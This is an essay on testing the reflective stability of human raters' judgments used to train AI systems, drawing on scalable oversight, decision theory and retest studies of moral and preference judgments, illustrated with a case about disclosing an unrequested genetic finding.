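# Reflective stability as a test of human judgments that no fact can check

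## Judgments that no fact can check, and the idea of testing them by reflection

A human judgment is reflectively stable if the person who made it still holds it after reconsidering it in certain stated ways. This matters to people who supervise AI systems because they train those systems partly on human opinions, and some of those opinions are about questions with no answer that anyone can look up, measure or prove.

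The common training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer asks a person, called a rater, to read two of an AI system's answers to the same question and pick the better one. Her choice on that occasion is her verdict. The developer collects many verdicts, trains a second model to predict them, and adjusts the AI system until its answers score well on those predictions. If the verdicts are wrong in some regular way, the system will tend to go wrong in the same way. The developer can catch such errors in arithmetic by comparing the verdicts with ground truth, an answer known independently of the judgment under test, but some other questions have no ground truth.

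### A result the patient did not ask for

Suppose a hospital analyses a man's genes to find the cause of his hearing loss. The laboratory also checks a list of other genes and finds a variant that gives him a high risk of bowel cancer. Nobody asked him beforehand whether he would want to hear about anything else. A doctor asks an AI system whether the hospital should tell him. Answer A recommends telling him, because regular examinations can catch the cancer early. Answer B recommends not telling him, because he agreed to a test for one purpose and may prefer to live without knowing. A rater has to choose between A and B.

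It would help her to know how many carriers of the variant fall ill and how well the examinations work. But two people who agree on every such figure can still disagree about whether to tell him, and professional bodies do disagree. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommends that laboratories report harmful variants in a list of 81 genes, whatever the reason for the test. The European Society of Human Genetics opposes routinely searching for them. Secondary findings are results that the laboratory looked for even though they are unrelated to the reason for the test. Taxer, Wimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions*, asked specialists in a European network for inherited cancer risk what their institutions do with such findings. Of 39 respondents in 15 countries, 31% said their institution reports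 findings in all 81 genes, 41% in some of them, and 26% in none.

Not all of that spread is moral disagreement. The survey concerned practice, and only 22% of the people invited gave usable answers. Several respondents whose institutions report on only some of the genes attributed this to their test panels or to a lack of guidelines for follow-up care. Still, a rater would have no agreed source for looking up the right answer.

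The American college has also changed its position. It first held that professionals must report on 57 genes regardless of what the patient wanted, but after wide criticism it let patients decline, as *The law of genetic privacy* recounts. Critics had objected that the rule violated patients' autonomy and clinicians' discretion, which no laboratory could have confirmed or refuted. By contrast, programs could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. Within a day, several independent programs had checked the proof's 17 million lines of code and found it valid, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

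In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if few could say precisely how. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. It is difficult even to say whether human judgment on the hospital question is flawed, because there is no standard to compare it with.

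### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. A typical method uses a second AI system as a critic. No lawyer has time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if the critic points to a few suspicious lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether they contain a mistake.

To test such a method, researchers need supervisors who know less than the model and other people who know more. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed the design now known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Non-experts then supervise the model as well as they can, without using the experts' help or writings. Afterwards, the experts judge how well the non-experts did. In Cotra's example, people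 with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and clinicians grade the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a small version of this. Their participants answered 100 specialised exam questions, or 100 questions about long stories that they had only five minutes to look through, and could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help they beat the assistant's score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These results come from four people per task, because the team excluded a fifth participant from each task who did so well alone that the model had little to add. The team also used existing answer keys instead of experts. The more recent *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps experts as the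 standard and describes success as a small gap between what non-experts achieve with a model and what experts would achieve.

An answer key and an expert both serve here to supply ground truth at the end. In the hospital case, an experimenter could call in a clinical geneticist, who would notice if a rater had misread the risk figures. But on whether to tell the patient, the geneticist would be giving her own judgment, and the rater's score would depend on which geneticist the experimenter called. A rater's choice of A would match policy at the institutions of the twelve respondents to Taxer and colleagues who report on the full list, but not at those of the ten who report nothing.

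Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on stand-in tasks with known answers, such as questions that are hard for laypeople but easy for specialists. This is sensible, but a method that succeeds on those tasks may still fail where no specialist knows the answer.

### What a person would say without her limitations

Irving and Askell faced the same difficulty earlier, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They start from the proposal that an AI system should learn what people value by asking them many questions, and give four reasons why direct answers will often be unreliable.

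People have biases, including ethical ones such as favouring their own group, and they tend to answer direct questions quickly and intuitively when a slower answer would be better. They also lack knowledge. For example, whether an injury counts as malpractice may depend on medicine and law that the person answering never learned. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thinking than a human can do. The correct answer may also differ between communities. Irving and Askell give the example of the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community the correct thing may be to return at least half. An experimenter could discover this by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return.

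All of this applies to the rater in the genetic finding case. She may lean towards A because it is the longer answer, or because her cousin died of bowel cancer. She may not know what the examinations involve, or may forget that the man's brothers and children could carry the same variant. The country she grew up in has probably influenced her sense of what a doctor owes a patient.

Irving and Askell nonetheless think the right answer is a meaningful concept. They imagine that someone points out the person's biases in a way that helps her avoid them, that she has access to all the world's knowledge, and that she can think for as long as she likes. Alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, could mean matching "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". They call this reflective equilibrium, though philosophers more often use that term for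 the state someone reaches by adjusting her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. A plainer name for the answer itself is the person's idealized judgment, which is what she would conclude with full information, unlimited time and no reasoning errors.

The definition is attractive because it gives the hospital question a correct answer, at least in principle, even if no one has settled whether anything is good independently of what people think. Irving and Askell think goodness in that independent sense can't be used as a training target for now.

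But the definition removes only bias, ignorance and shortage of time, and leaves the fourth limitation, the rater's community. Irving and Askell accept this, and expect disagreements between individuals and between cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium. So an idealized judgment belongs to one person, and two raters' idealized judgments about the patient might still conflict. In such cases, Irving and Askell say the AI system should recognise the disagreement, choose something reasonable on either view, or fall back on inaction while people deliberate further. They think a safe fallback like this usually exists, but it is little help to the doctor, for whom inaction amounts to following answer B.

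A single person may also have no such answer. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and they note that moral judgment draws on many brain areas, with reasoning playing a significant but restricted role. If that is right, removing the rater's biases need not reveal a settled opinion she already held. Her final opinion might depend on which bias someone pointed out first.

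The idea has lasted despite these doubts and disputes over which idealization should count. A version of it appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. The goal of amplified oversight, the paper's term for scalable oversight, is human feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as it would be if the human understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

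This requires less knowledge than Irving and Askell's version, since the imagined person needs only the system's own reasons rather than access to everything. AI systems may be able to help with those reasons. In debate, the method that both papers favour, two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying to expose the flaws in the other's answer. Nobody can supply unlimited reflection, however. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that biases can lead ordinary raters to decisions they would not endorse on deeper reflection, and that tired or unmotivated raters may simply fall back on the rule that longer is better. A rater who picked A for its length would presumably reject that reason if she noticed it, but one would have to ask her whether she would also reject the verdict.

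### From the ideal to a test

Nobody can observe an idealized judgment, but an experimenter can give a rater a little more of what she would have without limit in the ideal case, and see whether her verdict changes.

Irving and Askell came close to this when they discussed how to tell good judges of a debate from bad ones. They suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, known experts, or people who had more time to think. The last comparison is the most relevant to the hospital case because it does not require anyone who already knows the answer. Irving and Askell hoped to find filters of this kind for selecting judges, but added that researchers would first need questions with known answers to learn whether a filter works at all.

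It is still unclear whether giving raters more time to think improves their ratings. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute that draws on Irving and Askell, lists this among the problems to study and notes that slower raters produce fewer verdicts to train on. The agenda assumes that every output has a true quality which someone could in theory know, which is a safer assumption about computer code than about the patient.

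A test of reflective stability compares the rater with herself. The experimenter records her verdict and then puts probes to her, a probe being one kind of reconsideration. Say she chose A. The experimenter might ask her the same question again two weeks later, or put it in different words. He might have her spend twenty minutes writing down her reasons before she answers, or show her the best available case for B. Each time he records whether she still chooses A. If she switches to B, that is a reversal. If she stands by A after reconsidering it, A is her endorsed judgment, and if A comes through every probe in the stated set, it is reflectively stable with respect to that set. Over many raters and questions, the share of verdicts that are the same after a probe as before it is the survival rate. (AI safety researchers also use "reflective stability" for something else, the property of an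 AI system that would not alter its own goals if it examined them.)

Stability is only loosely linked to the rater's idealized judgment. If she has such a judgment, A and B cannot both match it, so a reversal means that at least one of her two verdicts did not match it, though it does not show which. Survival is harder to interpret, because a person can hold on to a mistake through any number of probes. It also depends on the probe, since a verdict that lasts through a two-week delay may change after the first good counterargument. An experimenter who reports that a verdict is stable therefore has to say which probes it survived.

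## Stating what the verdict is supposed to survive

No experiment could disprove a developer's claim that people would, on reflection, endorse telling the patient about his cancer risk. If most raters switch to answer B after twenty minutes' thought, the developer can reply that they needed an hour. If they switch after an hour, he can say that they were the wrong people, or that they had only become a little less sure of A. To make the claim testable, he has to specify in advance whose reflection he means, which probes those people go through, how much of each probe they get, and what counts as a change.

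Whether a judgment counts as changed depends on which answers are compared and how the change is measured. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants used a seven-point scale to rate their stance on policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They gave ratings at the start, after reflecting alone, and after a group discussion, and the researchers calculated how far each person moved at each stage and overall. Someone who went from 5 to 3 and back to 5 would have moved two points at each stage but not at all overall, so comparing only her first and last answers would make her look perfectly stable. The size of a move can also mislead. If 7 means strong support, someone who drops two points from 7 still supports the policy, but someone who drops two points from 5 now opposes it.

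Another option is to ask about regret. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked people who had ranked texts for fairness whether, after analysing a text in more detail, they would have liked to adjust their ranking. This takes little effort, but a person may say yes and then give the same ranking when she ranks the texts again.

### The definition and what follows from it

Let q be a question and v(q, 0) the verdict a rater gives on it at the start. Let c be a condition, meaning a probe in a stated amount, such as twenty minutes of writing down reasons, and let v(q, c) be her verdict under that condition. Then her verdict is stable relative to a set of conditions C if

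v(q, c) = v(q, 0) for every c in C.

Adding conditions to C can lower the share of stable verdicts or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. If a verdict is the same under every condition in a large set, it is the same under every condition in any smaller set inside it. But a verdict that is stable across the smaller set may change under one of the added conditions.

The share of verdicts that survive every condition can be much lower than the share that survive any one of them. Say 100 raters choose A, 90 of them still choose it after a two-week delay, and 80 still choose it after reading the best case for B. If the ten who switched after the delay are all among the twenty who switched after the counterargument, 80 verdicts survive both conditions. If the two groups don't overlap, only 70 do. With five conditions that 90% of verdicts each survive, the share that survive all five could be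 anything from 50% to 90%.

A stability figure therefore means nothing unless C is specified. If C is empty, every verdict is stable, so a researcher can always get a high figure by testing very little. If C includes exhaustion, threats and head injury, hardly any verdict is stable. The researcher has to choose a set between these extremes and defend the choice.

Replacing a condition with a stronger one is different from adding the stronger one alongside it. A rater who first chose A might switch to B after five minutes' thought and return to A after twenty, so stability may rise if an experimenter replaces the short session with the long one. A condition can also be a sequence of steps. Writing down reasons and then reading a counterargument is a different condition from reading the counterargument first.

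### Gilboa's criterion

Economists have a similar test for choices. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Gilboa (2010) calls a way of behaving rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it, and irrational if she does. He wants this definition in order to decide what theorists should do when people violate their theories. If people regret their choices once they understand the theory, it makes sense to teach it to them, but if they carry on without regret, the theory needs changing. He notes that experimenters can sometimes observe regret in behaviour by posing the same decision problem before and after the explanation, and that whether people regret a choice may vary with their education, profession or culture.

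A later version, which the economist Peter Hammond quotes, also covers a person who would like to choose differently in similar circumstances in future. This addition is useful for raters, since a rater may stick to A for this patient to avoid admitting a mistake, and then choose B for the next patient with the same variant.

Gilboa rules out new facts. A gambler who regrets a bet because it lost has not behaved irrationally, but someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X may regret her preferences as soon as a theorist points out the cycle. The hospital question needs the same rule. If a rater switches to B because she learns that the examinations work less well than she thought, she has corrected an error that anyone could have checked. The experimenter should give her the relevant facts before she first answers, to isolate the part of her verdict that nobody can check. Otherwise the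 probe can introduce new facts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, participants who reflected with an AI system were more likely to say that they had looked up outside information, and the system was designed to suggest a search when they asked it for facts. Some of the change in their judgments may have come from what they found.

The criterion has a gap, which Gilboa illustrates with choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. In Mongin's account (*The Allais paradox*, 2018), a person first chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then she chooses between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais thought that very prudent people would take the certain sum and then the 10% chance. But nobody can do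 both while maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If u(x) is the value of x million francs and u(0) = 0, taking the certain sum implies that u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), and so 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500). Taking the 10% chance implies the opposite, that 0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100).

Gilboa imagines two people who have both chosen this way. A decision theorist explains to them the principle they have violated. The woman understands it and wants to change her choice. The man doesn't follow the explanation and leaves his choice alone. By Gilboa's criterion, she behaved irrationally and he behaved rationally.

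Gilboa accepts this because he wants a term that helps theorists and decision makers talk to each other, rather than one that rewards cleverness. A researcher who tests raters has to be stricter, because if half of them fail to follow the case for B, their verdicts will survive it only because they didn't understand it, and the survival rate will go up. The researcher can ask each rater to restate the case in her own words, then report the results separately for those who manage it. Mongin similarly recommends that experimenters in decision theory collect people's reflective judgments as well as their choices, and pay special attention to the people who count as rational by those judgments.

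Selecting people this way is risky because an experimenter who finds the case for B convincing may conclude that anyone who rejects it has misunderstood it. A rater must be able to pass the check while still thinking the argument wrong, and whoever marks the restatements should not know how the rater voted.

Gilboa also separates two ideas that "justified on reflection" combines. A decision is objectively rational if some argument for it would persuade every reasonable person, and subjectively rational if nobody can persuade the person who made it that she was wrong. Objective rationality usually leaves many options open, as it probably does with A and B. A test of reflective stability gives only partial evidence of subjective rationality, because it can show that certain attempts to change a rater's mind failed, but not whether others would succeed.

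### Which ideal, and whose?

A researcher may be unable to derive the right C from the ideal it is meant to approximate. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes a family of theories on which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the ways her life might go. An idealized judgment about the patient applies the same idea to a single verdict. Philosophers, including Enoch and Sobel, dispute why anyone should defer to an idealized self at all, and even those sympathetic to the idea have trouble specifying it.

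One trouble is circularity. A novel might contain no falsehoods and no bad arguments, but regularly turn altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's idealized self have read it? Beforehand she would call it brainwashing, and afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. If the right process of reflection is the one she would choose once idealized, the definition is circular. It also excludes too little, because a skilled brainwasher would leave her grateful for the brainwashing. If the right process is the one she favours *now*, she may be torn between several, and she cannot be wrong about which to use. More information doesn't solve this, because she could know every fact about the patient and still not know how much weight to give to what he agreed to.

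So the experimenter should put little trust in a rater's claim, made after a probe, that it improved her thinking. He learns more by describing each probe beforehand, without saying which way it tends to push people, and asking whether she accepts it as a fair way to reconsider. He should also settle on C before he sees any verdicts. Otherwise he could keep the probes whose results he likes and explain away the others as distortions.

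Indeterminacy is a separate problem. A person who meets the same facts, books and arguments in a different order may end up with different values, even if she is fully informed by the end. This is called path dependence. For example, suppose a rater reads both a carrier's account of learning too late that he had cancer and an account of a man who never wanted to know. She may regard the patient's consent as a technicality if she reads the carrier's account first, but regard that account as emotional pressure if she reads it second.

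A test can look for this by sending raters along several routes and checking whether the routes agree. With r for writing down reasons and k for a counterargument, the check is whether

v(q, r then k) = v(q, k then r).

No rater can go through the second order without being influenced by the first, so in practice the experimenter splits the raters at random and compares the two groups. A large difference between the groups shows that the order mattered. The order may still have affected individuals when the group results are equal, because raters whom one order pushes towards A can cancel out raters whom it pushes towards B. Agreement between two routes is also little evidence about a third that nobody tried.

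Reflection has no natural stopping point. If a thousand years of thought by ten copies of a person would be good, a million years by a hundred copies would presumably be better, and someone could always add another round of checking. Real experiments stop after minutes or weeks because funding is limited. That is acceptable if experimenters state how much reflection they allowed, and ideally try more than one amount to see whether verdicts are still changing.

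Much of this vagueness may be tolerable. Perhaps most sensible routes lead to roughly the same verdict. If they don't, raters who take different routes may still rule out the same options. They could disagree about whether to tell the patient and yet all reject telling his employer.

### Too many ideal selves

Even an agreed process may produce more than one ideal self for a single person. The philosopher David Sobel raised this "too many voices" objection in 1994, and crazy88, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, summarises it with a co-author. A person's outlook changes over her life, so the fully informed and perfectly rational version of her at thirty may disagree with the version at sixty. Picking one of them looks arbitrary. Averaging them requires some way to trade off their views, and comparing the strength of preferences is no easier between two versions of one person than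 between two people. Assuming that they all agree would need its own defence.

In the post, crazy88 and the co-author reply by imagining a parliament of many simulated versions of the person, who start from different times, develop along different paths, and vote and trade with one another. They concede that this may not work as a definition of what is good for her, but they think it more plausible as a way of finding out, since she would know more about her own values if she knew how the parliament had voted. I find no reason in their argument to think she would learn about her values from a rigged or badly chosen parliament, and they themselves worry about whom to appoint.

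One of their worries is that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her mad, the mad versions of her would outvote the sane ones in a random selection.

In a test with real raters, v(q, 0) is only one sample of the first verdict. The experimenter can collect first verdicts on different days, and he should report the final verdict from each route separately before combining them. If he does combine them, he needs to fix the voting rule beforehand.

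Two of Sobel's three other objections rely on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one can spoil her judgment of another. If so, it matters a great deal whose reflection the experimenter tests. A rater who has spent ten years knowing that she carries a cancer variant understands something that other raters don't, but she may no longer be able to judge fairly what it would be like not to know. Reflection won't give one person both points of view, so the experimenter would do better to recruit raters with and without that experience and keep their results separate.

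### Protecting firm convictions

A rater might reasonably refuse some of these probes. If she has no settled view, open-ended reflection can only help her. But if she is already sure that doctors must never override a patient's wishes, a process she barely understands might lead her to abandon a principle she thinks worth defending. She can instead choose a procedure that she is fairly confident will not change her views drastically, and use it to work out the cases she is unsure about while leaving her firm convictions alone.

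A rater who removes from C the conditions most likely to change her verdict can only raise its stability, and the result doesn't show whether her conviction would have survived them. A conservative procedure also protects a prejudice as effectively as a principle. A reasonable compromise is to let raters veto kinds of influence, such as deception or exhaustion, but not arguments for a particular answer. The experimenter can then publish the list of vetoes with the survival rate.

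### Would people defer to reflection?

Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed about 1,000 US-based online workers. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most said they would keep their view even if a key fact turned out differently, for instance if there were strong evidence that the fetus was conscious. Over 80% thought they were unlikely to change their mind on a moral belief in the next ten years.

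The team then asked whether good social policy comes from each of seven sources, among them democracy, long thought, and debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. Respondents rated each source for society as it is, and again for an imagined society of very intelligent, educated and well-meaning people. They also rated each one supposing that this imagined society had reached the opposite of their own view, first in general and then on abortion. Agreement fell when the society's view opposed theirs, and fell further when the issue was abortion. But on average they still leaned towards agreement with every source except "friends and family".

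In a follow-up, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that neutral changes of wording made little difference. Agreement dropped when the question specified that the people deciding had different moral or political views from the respondent, and it was much lower when benevolent AIs replaced benevolent humans. A third survey of 1,000 Americans, in a post also called *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, compared five ways of instructing a powerful AI system. One instruction, close to an idealized judgment, was to do what its users would do if they had a very long time to think. Instructions that involved reflection were generally more popular than the rest. The most popular across the settings was to consider many possible outcomes and choose the best for society. Letting the company decide was very unpopular.

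These surveys suggest that many people would accept a process of reflection as a legitimate way to settle a dispute. The evidence may be weaker than it appears, because respondents tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, and most of them expected the outcome to be closer to their own view. More importantly, nobody in the surveys actually reflected. A rater can defer to a procedure without endorsing its verdict, just as a voter can accept an election result and still think the wrong candidate won. The 80% who expected to keep their moral beliefs were predicting their own stability, which an experimenter would still have to measure.

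### A claim that an experiment could refute

The developer's claim about the patient might, after all this, read as follows:

> This claim is about adults in Germany with no medical training who have read a one-page fact sheet on the variant and the examinations, who accept the probes below as fair, and who then choose answer A. Two weeks later, they judge the same two answers again, with the question reworded. A random half then spend twenty minutes writing down their reasons and afterwards read the best available case for B. The other half do the same in reverse order. Everyone chooses between A and B again after each of these two steps. In each half, at least 75% choose A on all three later occasions, and the shares who choose A at the end differ by no more than 10 percentage points between the halves.

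Only a switch to B counts as a change here, so a rater who keeps A with less confidence has not changed her verdict. The experimenter also reports the figures separately for raters who could restate the case for B. The thresholds of 75% and 10 points are matters of judgment, but he has to choose them before he starts. He should take into account the noise floor, which is the reversal rate when he asks the question again with nothing added. If 20% of raters switch at some point even with nothing added, a threshold of 75% allows only another 5% to switch because of the probes.

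The claim can now fail in more than one way. It is false if only 60% of either half hold on to A throughout. It is also false if 93% of one half and 80% of the other hold on to A throughout and nobody else returns to it, because the order of reflection mattered too much, even though both halves pass the 75% mark. Raters who start with B need a separate claim, with the best case for A as the counterargument. Both claims could be true, in which case these kinds of reflection would leave the two groups as far apart as they began.

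## Asking again after a delay and in different words

Suppose 100 raters judge the hospital question, read the best case for the other side two weeks later, and judge the question again. Thirty of them switch. Another 100 raters answer the same question twice, two weeks apart, with nothing to read in between, and 28 switch. People misread answers, click the wrong button, or find a question so close that they could go either way. That 28% is the noise floor, and an experimenter who didn't measure it would credit the argument with all 30 reversals instead of about two.

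The first probe should be plain repetition. The experimenter should assign raters to it at random and use the same questions and delay as for the other raters.

### A small retest of preferences between AI answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retests the kind of judgment that developers collect. Its 87 participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had earlier put to ChatGPT. A model had written both answers in each pair, one with access to personal details about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

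One might have expected more agreement, since participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. But the retest was very small. Sampling error alone makes an agreement rate anywhere from about 57% to 78% plausible, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people and so are not independent. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, although the team relied on it in deciding to test their models only on strong preferences. Some of the 24 mismatches may also involve an answer of "about the same" rather than a reversal, which would put the reversal rate below 32%.

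*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes an even smaller retest. Eight people rated how similar pairs of AI answers were, and each rated three pairs again with the order reversed, for a total of 24 comparisons. The larger retests of 2024 and 2025 are about moral choices.

### From agreement to an error rate

Assume that a rater has a settled view about each pair, and that each of her answers independently misreports it with probability e. An error here means a mistake about her own view. Whether the view is correct is a separate matter. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

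a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e),

and therefore

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

With a = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and e = 0.20. (The equation's second solution, 0.80, would mean that she usually picks the answer she likes less.) Each verdict is wrong 20% of the time, but 32% of pairs disagree because either verdict can be the wrong one. Both verdicts are wrong in another 4% of pairs, so about 6% of the verdicts that stay the same still don't match her view.

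The estimate of e is only as precise as the data. Agreement between 57% and 78% gives an e between 0.31 and 0.13. If eight of the 24 mismatches were ties and the experimenter leaves them out, agreement rises to 76% and e falls to 0.14.

Even so, an error rate near 0.20 would defeat the developer's claim about the hospital question. That claim required at least 75% of the raters who first chose A to choose it again on three later occasions. If all of them truly favoured A and no probe changed their minds, only 0.8³, or 51%, would choose it all three times. The claim could succeed only if e were below about 0.09 or if raters remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

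Noise also makes a minority verdict look less stable than a majority one. Suppose 90 of 100 raters truly favour A, 10 favour B, and e is 0.10. On average, 82 choose A the first time and 18 choose B. When the experimenter asks again, nine of the 82 switch and so do nine of the 18. The reversal rate is 11% for A and 50% for B, though nobody's view has changed and everyone is equally error-prone. The rate is higher for B because half of the first verdicts for B were errors by raters who favoured A. The experimenter therefore needs one noise floor for raters who start with A and another for those who start with B.

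### Remembered answers and real changes of mind

The derivation assumes that the second answer is a fresh one. If the rater remembers her first answer and repeats it in a share m of cases, agreement becomes

a = m + (1 − m)[(1 − e)² + e²].

With m = 0.25, the same 68% agreement implies e = 0.31 rather than 0.20. Memory hides noise, so a retest an hour later may show almost perfect agreement among people who would contradict themselves a month later.

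Real change has the opposite effect. If 22% of raters really changed their view over the three days, an error rate of only 0.10 would produce 68% agreement. A single retest can't distinguish these cases.

If errors are equally common on both occasions, about as many raters should move from A to B as from B to A, however popular A is. A clear imbalance suggests that something shifted the group's judgments. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) compared the two directions for two people who labelled writing in research papers. Each had 80 hidden repeats, and they kept 61 and 67 of their labels. The first changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, while the second changed a label to "annoying" twice and never away from it. Neither had clearly become more irritable. Balanced changes can still be real, because equal numbers of people may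 have changed their minds in each direction.

A third round gives more information about whether a reversal was noise or a reasoned change of mind. If a rater reversed through noise alone, one of her two answers was an error and we can't tell which, so her third answer is equally likely to match either. With e = 0.20, a rater who gave the same answer twice would reverse on the third occasion only 24% of the time. Under noise alone, then, people who have reversed once are more likely to reverse again than people who haven't are to reverse at all, whereas someone who changed her mind for a reason should mostly keep her new verdict.

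### Moral judgments a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked participants to judge the same six dilemmas in three rounds, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In the version printed in Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), one dilemma has a surgeon who could cut a healthy patient's artery during a routine operation and give his organs to five others. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that sends poisonous gas away from five workers and towards one. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the stories harder to recognise.

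Among the 288 people in the first two rounds, the correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66. About half of all ratings changed, and about 14% crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for the gas dilemma. These reversals averaged 3.56 points, so they were not mainly small slips from 3 to 5. More than half of the participants reversed on at least one dilemma, and most of those did so on only one or two, so the reversals did not come from a few careless people.

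The reversals would be no cause for concern if participants had thought the dilemmas over and found better reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in three ways, using the 241 people who completed the third round. The changes didn't tend to last. The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for someone who had already reversed, as expected if the changes were noise. People who scored higher on questionnaires about open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse, and two other measures of reflective thinking had only weak effects, in opposite directions. While 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma because of thought or discussion outside the study, they accounted for only about 19% of the reversals.

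The last result is the weakest evidence, because people often don't know why their judgments changed. Together, the three results make it unlikely that most of the reversals were reasoned, but they leave open other explanations, such as mood, tiredness and measurement error.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger retest, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions about 45 hours apart. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session among dozens of others, with the patients and their details in shuffled order. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

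That range measures how often people depart from their usual answer, so it should be compared with e, not with the 32% disagreement between two answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Error rates of 0.06 and 0.20 would make two answers disagree 11% and 32% of the time. The range probably understates the noise, since a person's usual answer is defined as whichever she gave more often. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would seem to depart from her usual answer only 34% of the time on average, although her error rate would be 50%. The 404 were also the most persistent of the 1,410 people who started, so ordinary raters may be less consistent.

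An earlier, smaller study shows that the noise floor depends heavily on the question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 52 people who chose which patient should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Where nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three disputed choices, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain the difference, because participants spent longer on answers that departed from their usual one (on one choice, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). An experimenter who measured the noise floor on easy questions would therefore set it far too low for the hospital question.

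### Changing the words

A verdict about the patient should not depend on whether the experimenter writes that 40% of carriers fall ill or that 60% stay well. Researchers usually test this by giving each wording to a different group. But opposite shifts can cancel out in such a comparison, as they can when the order of reflection varies. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore put different wordings to the same people. They tested four types of wording effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

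Within-subject tests have their own problem, because some people would have answered differently even if the wording had stayed the same. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to an AI system were. In three pairs, they judged that the two requests meant the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

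It is hard to say how much of this the wording caused, because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice. PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, does contain identical and nearly identical items, and the ratings in about 20% of those pairs differed by at least 15 points. Among the reworded PluriHarms pairs, 29% differed by more than 15 points. This suggests that wording had a modest effect, but the comparison is rough because the two groups rated different things.

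A better design gives half of the raters the same wording twice and the other half two different wordings in random order, with the same delay for both groups. If 20% of the first group and 26% of the second reverse their answers, rewording probably accounts for about 6 of the 26 percentage points. This may slightly overstate the effect of rewording, because raters who see new words are less likely to remember and repeat their first answers, so more of the random variation in their judgments shows up.

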